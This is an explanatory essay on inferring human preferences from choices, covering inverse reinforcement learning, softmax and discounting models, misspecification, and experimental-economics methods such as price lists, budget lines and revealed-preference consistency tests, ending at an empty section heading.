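# Learning human preferences from simplified decision problems: what it gains and what it misses

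## Why do human mistakes make it hard to learn preferences from choices?

Preference inference is the attempt to use people's choices to work out what they want. Economists, cognitive scientists and the engineers who decide which stories a social network shows next all do it. AI safety researchers are considering a broader use. People find it very hard to write down everything they care about in a form a machine could act on, so an AI system might instead learn human values by observing human behaviour. The AI researchers Steinhardt and Evans, in their 2017 essay *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, associate this proposal chiefly with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They think it is promising but has pitfalls that are easy to miss.

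People make mistakes, so a system that treats every choice as a sign of what someone wants will sometimes interpret an error as a preference. One way to avoid this is to learn only from simplified decision problems, which have few options, stated consequences and a short horizon. People probably choose well in such problems, which include laboratory games and choices between two small gambles. To judge this strategy, we first need to know how mistakes affect what the system infers.

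### From choices to a utility function

Here, a preference is what a person wants. A utility function represents a person's preferences by giving each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. Machine-learning researchers usually call this a "reward function".

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, given a model of how reward leads to behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning does the reverse, starting from a reward function and looking for good behaviour. In the standard set-up, the observer (usually an algorithm) knows the possible states of the world, the available actions, and how likely each action is to lead to each next state, but not the reward function. For example, when an expert parks a car, the observer can record how the driver uses the controls, take the physics from a simulator, and look for the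 reward function under which that driving makes sense.

The observer still needs the model of how reward leads to behaviour. The simplest candidate is that people always take the best option, but then a single slip would rule out the person's true utility function for good. Most work therefore uses softmax choice, in which better options are more likely and worse ones remain possible:

P(a) ∝ exp(α·U(a))

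Here P(a) is the probability that the person chooses option a, U(a) is the utility of that option (or its expected utility, if the outcome is uncertain), and ∝ means "proportional to", with the probabilities scaled to add up to one. α sets the amount of noise. At α = 0 every option is equally likely, and as α grows the person comes closer to choosing the best option every time. Someone who gives tea a utility of 1 and coffee a utility of 0 chooses tea about 73% of the time if α is 1, and about 95% if α is 3.

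Bayes' rule then runs the model backwards. The observer starts with a prior, a probability for each candidate utility function, and multiplies it by the probability of each observed choice under that candidate:

P(U | choices) ∝ P(U) × P(choice 1 | U) × P(choice 2 | U) × …

The result is the posterior, the probability of each candidate after the evidence. Suppose the observer considers only two candidates, a tea-lover (tea 1, coffee 0) and a coffee-lover (tea 0, coffee 1), thinks they are equally likely at first, and sets α to 1. After the person chooses tea once, the probability that they are a tea-lover is 73%, and after three teas in a row it is 95%. If the third cup is coffee instead, it cancels one of the teas and the probability returns to 73%. Over many cups, an occasional odd choice doesn't change the observer's conclusion.

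### Random and systematic error

That reassuring result depends on the errors being random. Systematic errors, which are predictable departures from optimal choice, don't average out. Suppose a coffee-lover wrongly believes the office coffee is decaffeinated, and so chooses tea every day. After ten cups, the observer's probability for "prefers tea" is above 99.99%, and more data makes the observer more confident in this false conclusion.

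The standard example is a smoker. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online textbook by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and two co-authors, describes a man called Fred who smokes every day, has tried several times to quit, still wants to, and is well informed about the health effects. Softmax noise can't explain Fred's behavior, because the formula never makes the worse of two options more likely than the better one, whatever the value of α. If Fred smokes on most of the occasions when he could abstain, an observer who assumes softmax choice and correct beliefs must conclude that he prefers smoking.

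A model can predict someone's choices very well and still get wrong what he values. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) make this point about a reluctant smoker in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. Steinhardt and Evans go further and imagine a smoker who would continue even if a universally effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is sure he would relapse. The theory that he values smoking would then make correct predictions in many situations, including ones nobody has observed, so more data of the same kind would not correct it. People can reach a different conclusion because they know something about addiction that they did not learn from his choices.

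Whether a man who would smoke under all those conditions prefers smoking depends partly on what "preference" means. *What are biases, anyway?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, separates revealed preferences (deduced from actions on the assumption that the person is fully rational), stated preferences (what the person reports, on the assumption that the report is accurate) and preferences as internal mental judgments. A strict economist might say the man does prefer smoking, whatever he reports. If "preference" means only the revealed kind, nobody ever chooses against their preferences and there is no problem to solve. But an AI assistant would still face a practical problem, because someone who wants to quit would not want it to offer him cigarettes at random moments.

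### False beliefs, limits and biases

Suboptimal choices, meaning those that serve a person's own preferences less well than another available option would, have at least three sources.

One kind of mistake is acting on a false belief, which an observer can't see. In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, someone walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes that the walker knew this will look for another motive and may decide that the walker wanted a stroll. The walker actually wanted a drink, and going to the café was sensible given the belief that it was open. Similarly, a patient who swallows a pill that doesn't work may think that it works, may have picked up the wrong box, or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference.

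People also make mistakes because their memory and computing power are limited. Some people repeatedly forget their passwords and have to reset them, and an observer who assumes perfect memory could infer that they enjoy doing so. Planning is hard too, because as a problem grows, the number of possible sequences of actions and events quickly becomes too large for any agent with limited time to check. Herbert Simon made a similar point in economics in 1955, when he proposed replacing the global rationality of "economic man" with behaviour that fits the information and computing power organisms really have (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*). There is some evidence that such limits produce patterns that can't be captured by treating mistakes as plain noise. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob et al., 2024) tested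 a model of decision-makers with a limited budget of computation. It matched or outperformed softmax models at inferring where people were heading, what speakers meant and which chess move came next. This result is modest, but the inferred budgets also correlated with players' skill, which suggests that they reflected something real about the players.

People also have biases, of which time inconsistency matters most here. Many people would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Hyperbolic discounting models this pattern by dividing the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. With k = 1, tomorrow's $110 is worth only $55 today, so the person takes the $100. Thirty days ahead, the $100 is worth about $3.23 and the $110 about $3.44, so the person prefers to wait, but changes their mind when day 30 comes.

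The distinction between limits and biases is not sharp. The agent-modelling textbook attributes an error to limits if the problem would defeat any agent once it was large enough, and to bias if the problem is trivial for a simple program but still hard for some people. It does not present this distinction as scientifically settled. Even the line between noise and bias is in some dispute. The abstract of *Noise and Bias*, a March 2026 economics talk, mentions recent work suggesting that some well-known behavioural anomalies are just regularities in the noise. For inferring preferences, the label matters less than whether the observer's model allows for the error at all.

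A model with no room for human mistakes is misspecified, meaning that its account of how people choose is false. A model can also be misspecified when the person has done nothing foolish. If it wrongly assumes that someone could have taken an action, it may infer that they strongly wanted to avoid that action. If the person knows more than the model assumes, a sound plan can look irrational. Sometimes it is unclear what counts as an action. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video of two pilots, one of whom is attacked and hits back by reflex. It is unclear whether the blow reflects his values. An algorithm that uses an off-the-shelf classifier to pick out actions in the video already assumes an answer, and it can't check that answer because it never observes the mental process behind the blow.

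### Alice and the nine-day deadline

Steinhardt and Evans's main worked example is about procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she either works or waits. Working lowers her utility by 1 unit and later brings a reward R, minus a tiny penalty for each day she has delayed. After the deadline she can't get the reward. The observer knows the size of both losses and has to infer R, which is how much Alice cares about the task. She waits for eight days and does the work on the ninth.

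In a nearly identical example from the textbook, each day of delay lowers the payoff by 0.1. If R is 4, Alice nets 3 by working on day one, 2.9 on day two and 2.2 on day nine. If R is below 1, the work is never worth doing. A perfectly rational person therefore does the task at once or not at all.

Steinhardt and Evans ran IRL with two models. Their "Optimal" model treats Alice as a softmax chooser with an unknown amount of noise. After six days of waiting, it assigns a very high probability to R being too small to make the work worthwhile, meaning that Alice doesn't care. A rough calculation shows why. Someone who doesn't care and chooses with little noise waits almost every day. Someone who does care must be choosing more or less at random to wait so often, and the chance of waiting eight days in a row by flipping a coin is only 1 in 256. In the textbook's version, with two days left, this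 model gives a probability of just 0.005 that the agent will do the work at the last minute.

Then Alice does the work. A careful person who didn't care about finishing would almost never do that, so the observer drops its favoured explanation and concludes that her choices are mostly random. Random choices carry no information about R, so after nine days of watching Alice, the observer's estimate of how much she wants to finish jumps back to roughly where it started. The observer also wrongly believes that she is wildly erratic.

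The "Possibly Discounting" model allows for the same softmax chooser and also for a hyperbolic discounter. To see what the addition does, take R = 4 and k = 2, both among the values that the textbook's code considers, and suppose that Alice expects to stick to whatever plan she makes today. Discounting divides tomorrow's costs and rewards by 3 and those of the day after by 5. If she works today, the reward comes tomorrow. Each morning she compares two numbers:

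| Day | Value of working today | Value of working tomorrow | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.45 | waits |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.37 | waits |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.31 | waits |
| 9 | 0.07 | none (deadline) | works |

Each day before day nine, she prefers to do the work tomorrow because the effort is immediate and the reward comes later. On day nine she can't delay any longer, and doing the work is worth 0.07 to her, compared with zero for giving up. So a person who cares a good deal about the task produces exactly the observed sequence with hardly any randomness in her choices. Someone who chose by flipping a coin each day would produce it about once in 512 tries.

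When the model includes this possibility, it never becomes confident that Alice doesn't care. In the textbook's version, it gives a probability of about 0.2 to Alice doing the work at the last minute. Once she does, its estimate of the reward rises and its estimate of the noise barely changes. The probability of last-minute work is still fairly low because the model also includes people who really don't care and discounters so impatient that they would skip the task even on the last day.

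The example is an easy case because it is a simulation whose designers built in the bias that causes the delay. Alice might have been late for some other reason. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (Shah et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who loses sleep over a deadline and then misses it. The natural explanation is the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. A softmax observer cannot favour that explanation over the opposite one, that the student overestimated the time needed and wanted to finish even later. A model of hyperbolic discounting would not help either.

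### How much does a wrong model matter?

No model of human choice is exactly right. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) say that the common models (perfect optimality, softmax choice and the related causal entropy maximisation) are all misspecified for humans. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) adds that it will never be realistic to expect a model with no misspecification. It therefore matters whether a slightly wrong model of choice leads to only slightly wrong conclusions about preferences.

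How much human mistakes interfere with learning preferences depends on the kind of mistake. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that, for problems with continuous actions and any set of observations, one can construct a human whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. This construction is contrived, because it changes behaviour at exactly the actions the observer saw. Their second result rules out such cases by assuming, roughly, that raising the reward for chocolate never pushes a chocolate-lover towards vanilla. The expected squared error in the inferred reward is then at most a constant times the gap between the model and the person's real behaviour. In their experiments, with simulated biases and with human players of a lunar-landing game, small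 gaps did not produce large errors.

This bound keeps the error small when a model is nearly right, but it helps Alice's observer little. Given how much she really cares, a low-noise optimal model predicts that she will work on day one, but she waits for eight days. Because the prediction is so far from what she does, the bound permits a large error.

One broad way to respond is to model the errors, as Evans and colleagues do with algorithms that infer a person's biases and preferences together. Another is to keep the simple softmax model but collect choices in settings where people make few systematic errors, so that the model is close to true. Steinhardt and Evans briefly mention one such setting, in which people pick their favourite photos from a display. People can see everything they need to know, and there is no deadline that might lead them to procrastinate.

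## How do simple decision problems get round those mistakes?

The softmax observer is badly wrong about Alice's preferences when it infers them from her nine days of delay, but it may do well with a ten-second choice between two prizes. Some simple decisions like this occur naturally, and experimenters can design others. Researchers hope that a utility function learned from easy decisions will still describe the same person when the decisions get harder.

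Experimental economists have measured preferences in roughly this way for decades. AI safety researchers tend to mention the idea as one option while arguing for something else. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, does so in a post about what he calls the easy goal inference problem. He imagines an AI system with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The system has to turn this table into a reasonable account of what the person wants. Christiano thinks the problem is wide open even with those advantages, and that it would still be very hard if the person lived in a toy universe and made relatively simple decisions. But he accepts that researchers can solve it in "sufficiently narrow domains", where people behave approximately rationally and a simple model of their errors is approximately right.

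His example of a narrow domain is driving from A to B. He doubts that the approach would work for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies, because the consequences of those decisions spread beyond any simple domain. A city planner who widens a road can't know how traffic will respond over twenty years or compare every possible street plan. She may also give too much weight to what voters will notice before the next election. An observer who assumed she had chosen well would mistake the resulting errors for her preferences.

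In his grant summary for the Future of Life Institute's *Inferring Human Values* project, Evans notes that people often plan worse routes than Google Maps because they can't compare as many paths. An observer who assumed perfect planning might conclude that a driver on a slow road liked the scenery. Whether a domain is narrow enough to avoid this problem depends on which preference the observer wants to learn. Christiano's example works if the observer only wants to know the destination, since a driver who takes a poor route still ends up where she meant to go. It works less well if the observer wants to know how much she values her time.

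Simple settings let the observer do without an explicit model of human mistakes, but Christiano argues that a system meant to outperform human experts needs a model of theirs. He allows that inverse reinforcement learning in simple domains could be a building block for something more general, though he expects this to take new ideas.

Evans's 2015 doctoral thesis, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences*, models the mistakes. Its second chapter develops ways to learn the preferences of people who have false beliefs or are inconsistent over time. Evans observes that inference gets harder when a person's beliefs are inaccurate, and also when they merely might be. A simple setting can therefore help even with people who weren't going to make a mistake. Suppose the man walking to the closed café knew it was closed and wanted a stroll. The observer still can't conclude much, because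 a thirsty man who believed the café was open would have done the same. If the observer had seen someone tell the man that the café was closed, his walk would be much better evidence that he wanted a stroll.

### Removing the errors one at a time

In another project summary for the Future of Life Institute, Evans attributes suboptimal real-world choices to hard planning problems, ignorance of causal structure and inconsistency over time. An experimenter can address each of these causes, and carelessness, separately.

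Beliefs are the most important case. Outside the laboratory, the observer has to guess what a person thinks will happen, but an experimenter can tell the person the odds, for example that a gamble has a 50% chance of paying £20 and otherwise pays nothing. The observer can then put 0.5 into the expected-utility formula instead of a guess.

An invented example shows how much depends on that number. A subject values the gamble at £8, meaning that she would be equally happy with £8 for certain. Its average payoff is £10. Suppose that her utility for an amount of money x is u(x) = x^a. If a = 1 she is risk-neutral and values any gamble at its average payoff, and if a is below 1 she is risk-averse and values it at less. Getting nothing has a utility of zero, so her indifference implies:

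8^a = 0.5 × 20^a

(20/8)^a = 2

a = ln 2 / ln 2.5 ≈ 0.76

She looks risk-averse. But suppose that she privately believed the chance of winning was 40%. The second line becomes 2.5^a = 1/0.4 = 2.5, so a = 1 and she is risk-neutral. She has said £8 in both cases, and the observer can account for it with any of these pairs:

| Chance of winning, as she sees it | Implied a | Attitude to risk |
|---|---|---|
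| 30% | 1.31 | risk-seeking |
| 40% | 1.00 | risk-neutral |
| 50% | 0.76 | risk-averse |
| 60% | 0.56 | more risk-averse |

Stating the odds settles which row the observer uses, but that row is true only if the subject accepts the stated odds. She might suspect that the experimenter has rigged the draw to save money, or just feel unlucky. Experimenters can make the odds easier to believe by using a physical device. If the gamble depends on drawing a red counter from a bag of red and blue ones, the subject can count them first. She can also toss her own coin to decide which colour wins, which makes her chance 50% whatever the bag contains. But if she accepts that the chance is 50% and then gives it too little weight when she decides, she will still say £8 and the observer will still call her risk-averse.

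Planning is easier to deal with. Someone who chooses among three actions at each of ten steps has 59,049 possible sequences to compare, while someone who chooses once has only three options. When subjects play games against each other, each also has to predict what the others will do, and simplicity seems to help there too. *Studying Strategic Thinking*, a set of economics slides, describes models in which players follow rules of thumb. In simple games, their decisions look like equilibrium play, where everyone responds in the best way to everyone else, but in more complex games the same rules may lead to systematic departures from it. If the game is simple enough, an observer who assumes equilibrium could therefore interpret the players' choices correctly despite being wrong about how they think. It is hard to know in advance how simple a problem has to be. The agent-modelling textbook cites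 laboratory experiments in which people made systematic errors in small sequential problems that a computer solves easily.

A short horizon also keeps the observer itself from confusing a means to a later goal with something the person enjoys. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks will predict their actions correctly 99% of the time. A model that has the goal right but is slightly wrong about how the work leads to it could easily do worse, in which case an observer that judges models by their predictions would choose the false one. A single choice between two prizes avoids this problem because the choice serves no later goal, unless the subject is, for example, trying to impress the experimenter.

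Experimenters usually avoid time inconsistency by paying people immediately, but this works because all the consequences arrive together. If a $100 payment and a $110 payment would both come d days from now, hyperbolic discounting divides both by 1 + kd, so the larger one stays ahead for every value of k and the subject's impatience doesn't affect the choice. Paying on the spot is the simplest way to arrange this, and it avoids any doubt about whether the money will arrive. It wouldn't work for Fred, the reluctant smoker. An experimenter could offer him a choice between a cigarette and £1, with either handed over at once, but he would face his usual temptation because most of the harm from the cigarette would still come years later.

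The remaining mistake is carelessness, which experimenters reduce with payment and practice. A subject who knows that her answers are hypothetical has little reason to think about them. Experimenters therefore try to make their tasks incentive-compatible, meaning that she does best by reporting her true preference. In the softmax formula, a bigger difference in utility between two options has the same effect as a bigger α, so higher stakes should make errors rarer, though real people's errors may not shrink as fast as the formula predicts. Practice rounds also help, by letting the subject press the wrong button before any money is at stake.

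Payment and practice do little to correct the other errors. A subject who is wrong about the odds, and is not told so, will make the same mistake with larger sums, even if they think more carefully.

### Two standard tasks

In a price list, the experimenter asks a series of similar questions and looks for the point where the subject's answer changes. To find out what a 50% chance of £20 is worth to someone, the experimenter might write out twenty rows, each offering a choice between the gamble and a guaranteed amount of cash, from £1 in the first row to £20 in the last. One subject might take the gamble in the early rows and switch to the cash at about £8. The experimenter then draws one row at random and gives her whatever she chose in it.

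The random draw gives her a reason to answer honestly. Suppose she wants to seem bold and takes the gamble in every row up to £12. If the experimenter draws the £10 row, she receives a gamble that is worth £8 to her when she could have had £10. Her answer determines whether she gets the gamble or the cash in the drawn row, but it can't change the amount of cash on offer, so she gains nothing by bargaining.

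Charles Holt and Susan Laury published the best-known price list for risk in 2002. Both of their options are gambles. The safer one pays $2.00 or $1.60, and the riskier one pays $3.85 or $0.10. There are ten rows. In the first row, each gamble has a 10% chance of paying its higher prize. The chance rises by ten percentage points per row, until both higher prizes are certain in the last. Here are five of the rows, with the choices of a risk-neutral person and of someone with a = 0.76, the value that the £8 answer implied:

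| Chance of higher prize | Average payoff, safer | Average payoff, riskier | Risk-neutral person | Person with a = 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 | safer | safer |
| 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 | safer | safer |
| 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 | riskier | safer |
| 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 | riskier | riskier |
| 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 | riskier | riskier |

The experimenter counts the safer choices. A risk-neutral person makes four and then switches to the riskier ones. Someone with a = 0.76 makes five, giving up an average of about 18 cents in the fifth row to avoid a coin toss that might leave her with ten cents.

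The number of safer choices gives only a range for a. Anyone with a between about 0.59 and 0.85 makes five safer choices, so the observer can't tell those people apart without adding rows. The last row offers $2.00 or $3.85 with no risk, so a subject who picks $2.00 has probably misread the instructions. Someone who switches back and forth between the columns may also have misread the instructions, or may be choosing with a lot of noise.

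The count also depends on beliefs, as the £8 valuation did. Suppose a risk-neutral subject is told the chance is 50% but believes it is 40%. The safer gamble has the higher average payoff at 40%, so she chooses it in the fifth row. In the sixth row, she is told 60% but believes 50%, so she chooses the riskier gamble. She makes five safer choices in total, the same number as a risk-averse person who believes the stated chances.

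Budget lines let the subject choose from a whole range of options at once. Suppose she has two accounts, labelled heads and tails, and a coin toss will decide which one pays her. She could have £20 in heads and nothing in tails. Each £1 she gives up in heads adds £2 to tails, so she could also have nothing in heads and £40 in tails, or any combination in between. A line on a screen shows all the combinations, and she clicks on the one she wants. The safest is £13.33 in each account, because she gets the same amount however the coin lands. A risk-neutral person chooses £40 in tails and nothing in heads, for an average payoff of £20.

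Most people who dislike risk should click somewhere between those two points, and the place they choose provides an estimate of a. Call the amount in heads x and the amount in tails y. At the subject's favourite point, she can't gain by moving another penny. The utility lost by taking a penny out of heads, which is proportional to x^(a−1), must equal the utility gained by adding two pence to tails, which is proportional to 2·y^(a−1). Rearranging gives:

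(y/x)^(1−a) = 2

With a = 0.5, she wants four times as much for tails as for heads, so she clicks on £6.67 and £26.67. With a = 0.76, the ratio is about 17, and she chooses £2.08 for heads and £35.84 for tails. The observer reads the ratio off the screen and solves for a. One click gives a single value of a, whereas ten answers to the price list gave a range. But the task is harder. A subject who finds the line confusing might click near the middle because it looks reasonable, and the observer would still calculate an attitude to risk from that click.

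An experimenter usually shows the subject many lines with different slopes. When two lines cross, her choice on one may contradict her choice on the other, and economists use these contradictions to score how consistent she is.

Both tasks normally make the subject give a single answer, even when she likes two options equally or can't decide between them, and the observer records her pick as something she wanted more. To avoid this, Gerasimou (2021) let subjects select several options from each menu in a laboratory experiment without any risk, which included both forced-choice and free-choice versions. He then looked for the parts of each subject's behaviour that reflected strict preference, indifference or indecision. A softmax model can describe someone who picks each of two options half the time, but it can only represent her as indifferent, even if she is undecided.

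### Control over the questions

An experimenter can also ask questions the subject would never face in ordinary life, and repeat them. If a subject chooses the better of two options 73% of the time, a single choice has a 27% chance of being wrong. If she faces the same choice eleven times, and each answer is independent of the others, there is about a 95% chance that she picks the better option in a majority of them. Real repetitions aren't fully independent, because people remember what they said, so experimenters usually scatter repeated questions among others.

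Testing the same person repeatedly is especially useful because everyday data often come from different people. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a candidate whose support rises by 2% after a speech. If pollsters ask different voters each time, they can't tell whether 2% of people switched to her or 6% switched to her and 4% switched away. An experimenter who keeps the same subjects can see who changed. In his dissertation, *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time*, Wiegand (2026) measured people's discounting repeatedly and found that it varied systematically within the same individual. A single measurement would have missed this variation, and an observer might have treated the result as a fixed fact about the person.

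Randomising the position of the options helps with habits, such as some people's tendency to choose whatever is on the left of the screen. If the gamble is always on the left, the observer will think that these people like risk. When the computer chooses the side at random, the habit favours the gamble and the cash equally often, so it looks like noise. This turns a systematic error into a random one, which softmax inference handles fairly well. Randomising works only for errors tied to something that the experimenter can shuffle, so it can't remove the effect of a subject's belief that she is unlucky.

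A computer task also removes the problem of deciding what counts as an action. Steinhardt and Evans point out that a program can store exactly what was on a person's screen and every click that followed. The observer doesn't need to work out from a video whether a movement was deliberate.

Perhaps the greatest advantage of control is that the experimenter can choose questions for which rival utility functions predict different answers, though finding such questions takes some thought. The £8 subject might be risk-averse, with a = 0.76, and believe the stated 50%, or she might be risk-neutral and think her chance is 40%. Raising the stakes would not help the observer tell which theory is right. If the prize is £40, both predict that she will value the gamble at £16, and their predictions also match for any larger prize.

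Changing the losing outcome does separate them. If the gamble pays £20 for a win and £10 for a loss, the risk-neutral subject who expects to win 40% of the time values it at £14, while the risk-averse subject who accepts the odds values it at £14.79. An experimenter could offer her a choice between the gamble and £14.40 in cash, but the two values differ by only 79p, so a moment's inattention could change her choice.

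A budget line better distinguishes risk aversion from doubt about the odds. Suppose the original £20 depended on a coin landing heads, and the doubtful subject thinks heads has a 40% chance. The experimenter now lets each subject divide £20 between a heads account and a tails account at equal prices, so each £1 taken from one adds £1 to the other. The risk-averse subject who trusts the coin puts £10 in each account, while the risk-neutral subject who distrusts it puts all £20 in tails. It would take a lot of noise to confuse these two responses.

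Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a general theory. They study identifiability, which is whether the data could in principle single out one reward function. In standard IRL, the observer watches an agent in one fixed environment, and many reward functions usually fit its behaviour. Amin and Singh instead let the observer choose a series of environments, which differ in what the agent's actions lead to, and watch the same agent in each.

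An observer might fail to find the reward function for two reasons. The first is that the same preferences can be written down as different rewards. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. An agent that is indifferent to everything could also behave in any way, so no experiment can rule out indifference. The second reason is that the environment never gives the agent a reason to act differently under different reward functions. More experiments can remove this second kind of ambiguity.

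Their example is a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest route to a square called x. The agent may value only x, or it may also value a second square, y, a little less and pass through y whenever that adds no steps. Watching more trips through the same maze won't show which is true. The experimenter can move the walls to test whether y attracts the agent, and then arrange them to find out how much. In one maze, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a fifth, this means roughly that y is worth at least 21% as much as x.

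When the experimenter can make any action lead anywhere, Amin and Singh prove that a small number of experiments is enough. Their method has two stages:

1. The experimenter finds the best and worst states by a knockout tournament. In each state the agent can stay where it is or move to a partner state, and its choice reveals which of the two it prefers. One experiment can compare many pairs at once, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. A similar tournament finds the worst.
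2. The experimenter places every other state on the scale between them. In each state the agent can stay, or take a gamble with probability α of going to the worst state and 1 − α of going to the best. If it takes the gamble, the experimenter raises α, and if it stays, the experimenter lowers α. Each answer halves the range in which the point of indifference could lie.

If the worst state has a reward of 0 and the best has a reward of 1, the reward of any other state is 1 − α at the point of indifference. By a rough count, 30 experiments would be enough to measure 1,000 states to an accuracy of 0.001. The second stage works like a price list, except that the experimenter uses each answer to choose the next question.

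Amin and Singh think it is unrealistic for an experimenter to have that much power, so they also study one who must choose from a limited set of environments. They recommend picking the environment that is guaranteed to rule out the most remaining reward functions, observing the agent, and repeating. They prove that this needs only somewhat more experiments than the best possible strategy. They then simulated an agent in a 10-by-10 grid, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The experimenter could change the grid only by building walls. On average, even the best single-maze method misjudged some square by more than 5 points, half the value of the best square. This is a strong argument for varying the environment, although the agent was simulated and the reward function was made up for the test.

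The proofs assume that the agent chooses optimally in every environment. In the second stage above, one wrong answer makes the experimenter discard the half of the range that contains the truth and never go back to it. Repeating each question would protect against occasional slips but not against a false belief. Suppose the worst outcome is £0, the best is £20, and the £8 subject chooses between £8 and various gambles on those two outcomes. She is indifferent when the stated chance of winning is 50%, so the method assigns £8 a utility of 0.5. If she is risk-neutral but believes that this chance is actually 40%, her utility for £8 is 0.4, and the method will still return 0.5 however often the question is repeated.

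## Do people choose close to optimally in simple tasks?

Learning preferences from simple settings only works if people choose well in them. This is hard to check, because judging whether someone's choice is good seems to require already knowing what they want. Researchers have found two partial ways around this. Economists look for choices that contradict each other, which no single set of preferences could explain. Psychologists use tasks that have a right answer, such as saying which way a pattern tilts, and count the mistakes.

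### Choices that contradict each other

Suppose a subject sees two budget lines. The first is the one described earlier, which runs from £20 in heads to £40 in tails, and the second has the amounts the other way round. She makes these choices:

| Budget line | What she chose | What she could have had |
|---|---|---|
| £20 in heads or £40 in tails | £16 heads, £8 tails | £10 heads, £20 tails |
| £40 in heads or £20 in tails | £10 heads, £15 tails | £16 heads, £12 tails |

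On the first line, she chose £16 and £8 over £10 and £20, which is better than the £10 and £15 she chose on the second. She therefore seems to prefer £16 and £8 to £10 and £15. But on the second line she turned down £16 and £12, which is better than £16 and £8, so she seems to have the opposite preference too. If she prefers more money to less, no utility function fits both choices.

The generalised axiom of revealed preference rules out contradictions like this one, including those that appear only across a chain of three or more choices. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if someone's choices from budget lines satisfy the axiom, some well-behaved utility function fits all of them.

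Few people satisfy the axiom perfectly, so economists also use Afriat's efficiency index, which measures how bad the contradictions are by how far every budget would have to shrink before they disappeared. On the first line, £10 is 50% of the most she could have in heads and £15 is 37.5% of the most she could have in tails, so together they use 87.5% of her budget. With slightly less than that, she couldn't have afforded this combination, and her first choice would no longer show that she preferred it to this one. Undoing the other comparison would mean shrinking the budgets to 80%. The index uses the smaller cut, so her score is 0.875. A perfectly consistent person scores 1.

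Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave this test to 1,182 adults from an online panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. After two practice rounds, each subject made a choice on each of 25 randomly drawn budget lines. At the end, the computer picked one round and paid the subject what they had earned in it, at €0.25 per point. The average index was 0.881. About 23% of the subjects never contradicted themselves, and 45% scored above 0.95, a threshold the economist Hal Varian suggested for treating someone as a utility maximiser.

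To see how demanding the test was, Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 subjects who clicked at random. Their scores averaged 0.659, and only about 5% scored above 0.925, compared with more than half of the real subjects. On average, the largest consistent set of each real subject's choices contained about 22 of the 25. These results are encouraging for an observer who uses a softmax model, which allows for a few odd choices.

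The scores also depended on who was choosing. Subjects aged 16 to 34 averaged 0.920, and those aged 65 and over averaged 0.843. Choi and colleagues report that 93 students and staff averaged 0.954 in an earlier laboratory version at Berkeley, even though its 50 lines gave them more chances to contradict themselves. A task simple enough for students may therefore be too hard for many others. The scores probably reflect some real skill at making decisions, because among Dutch households with similar incomes and education, those whose finances were run by a more consistent person tended to be wealthier.

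### Consistent mistakes

Consistency is a weaker requirement than choosing well. A subject who always puts all her points in the blue account gets a perfect consistency score of 1, because her choices maximise the amount in blue. But the computer is equally likely to pay from either account, so whenever points are cheaper in red, she gives up money and gets nothing in return. Choi and colleagues found 29 subjects who behaved almost exactly like this. The coffee-lover who wrongly believes the office coffee is decaffeinated would also count as consistent, since he chooses tea every day.

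In their 2013 working paper, Choi and colleagues use a stricter test that catches some of these mistakes. They take each subject's 25 choices and add 25 imaginary ones with the two accounts swapped. Someone who knows that the accounts are equally likely to pay should be happy with the swapped choices too. The subject who put £16 in heads and £8 in tails could have had £8 in heads and £24 in tails. She would still have had a 50% chance of £8, but the other possible payment would have been £24 instead of £16. Her choice was a mistake whatever her attitude to risk, and the test catches it because the choice is inconsistent with its swapped version.

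With the swapped choices included, the average index fell from 0.881 to 0.733. Some fall was to be expected, because adding choices can never raise the index. The random clickers' 0.659 can't fairly be compared with 0.733, because it came from 25 choices without their swapped versions. Still, many subjects who looked fairly consistent were giving up money they could have had.

The stricter test relies on two reasonable assumptions, that the subject wants more money and that each account has a 50% chance of paying. It misses any bias compatible with both. Suppose a subject acts as if the account with less money always has a 60% chance of paying, perhaps because she thinks she is unlucky, but otherwise cares only about her average payoff. When giving up £1 in one account adds less than £1.50 to the other, she will split the money equally between the accounts. Her choices will never contradict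 each other, with or without the swapped choices, and an observer who assumes that she accepts the odds will conclude that she dislikes risk.

This case may be realistic. Choi and colleagues report that many subjects' choices fit a utility function with a kink at the equal split, which is the pattern this pessimist would produce. One interpretation is that these subjects were averse to disappointment, meaning that they especially disliked ending up with the worse of two outcomes. Their clicks would look the same whether they had this unusual preference and chose well or made a systematic error by misjudging the odds.

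### Tasks with a right answer

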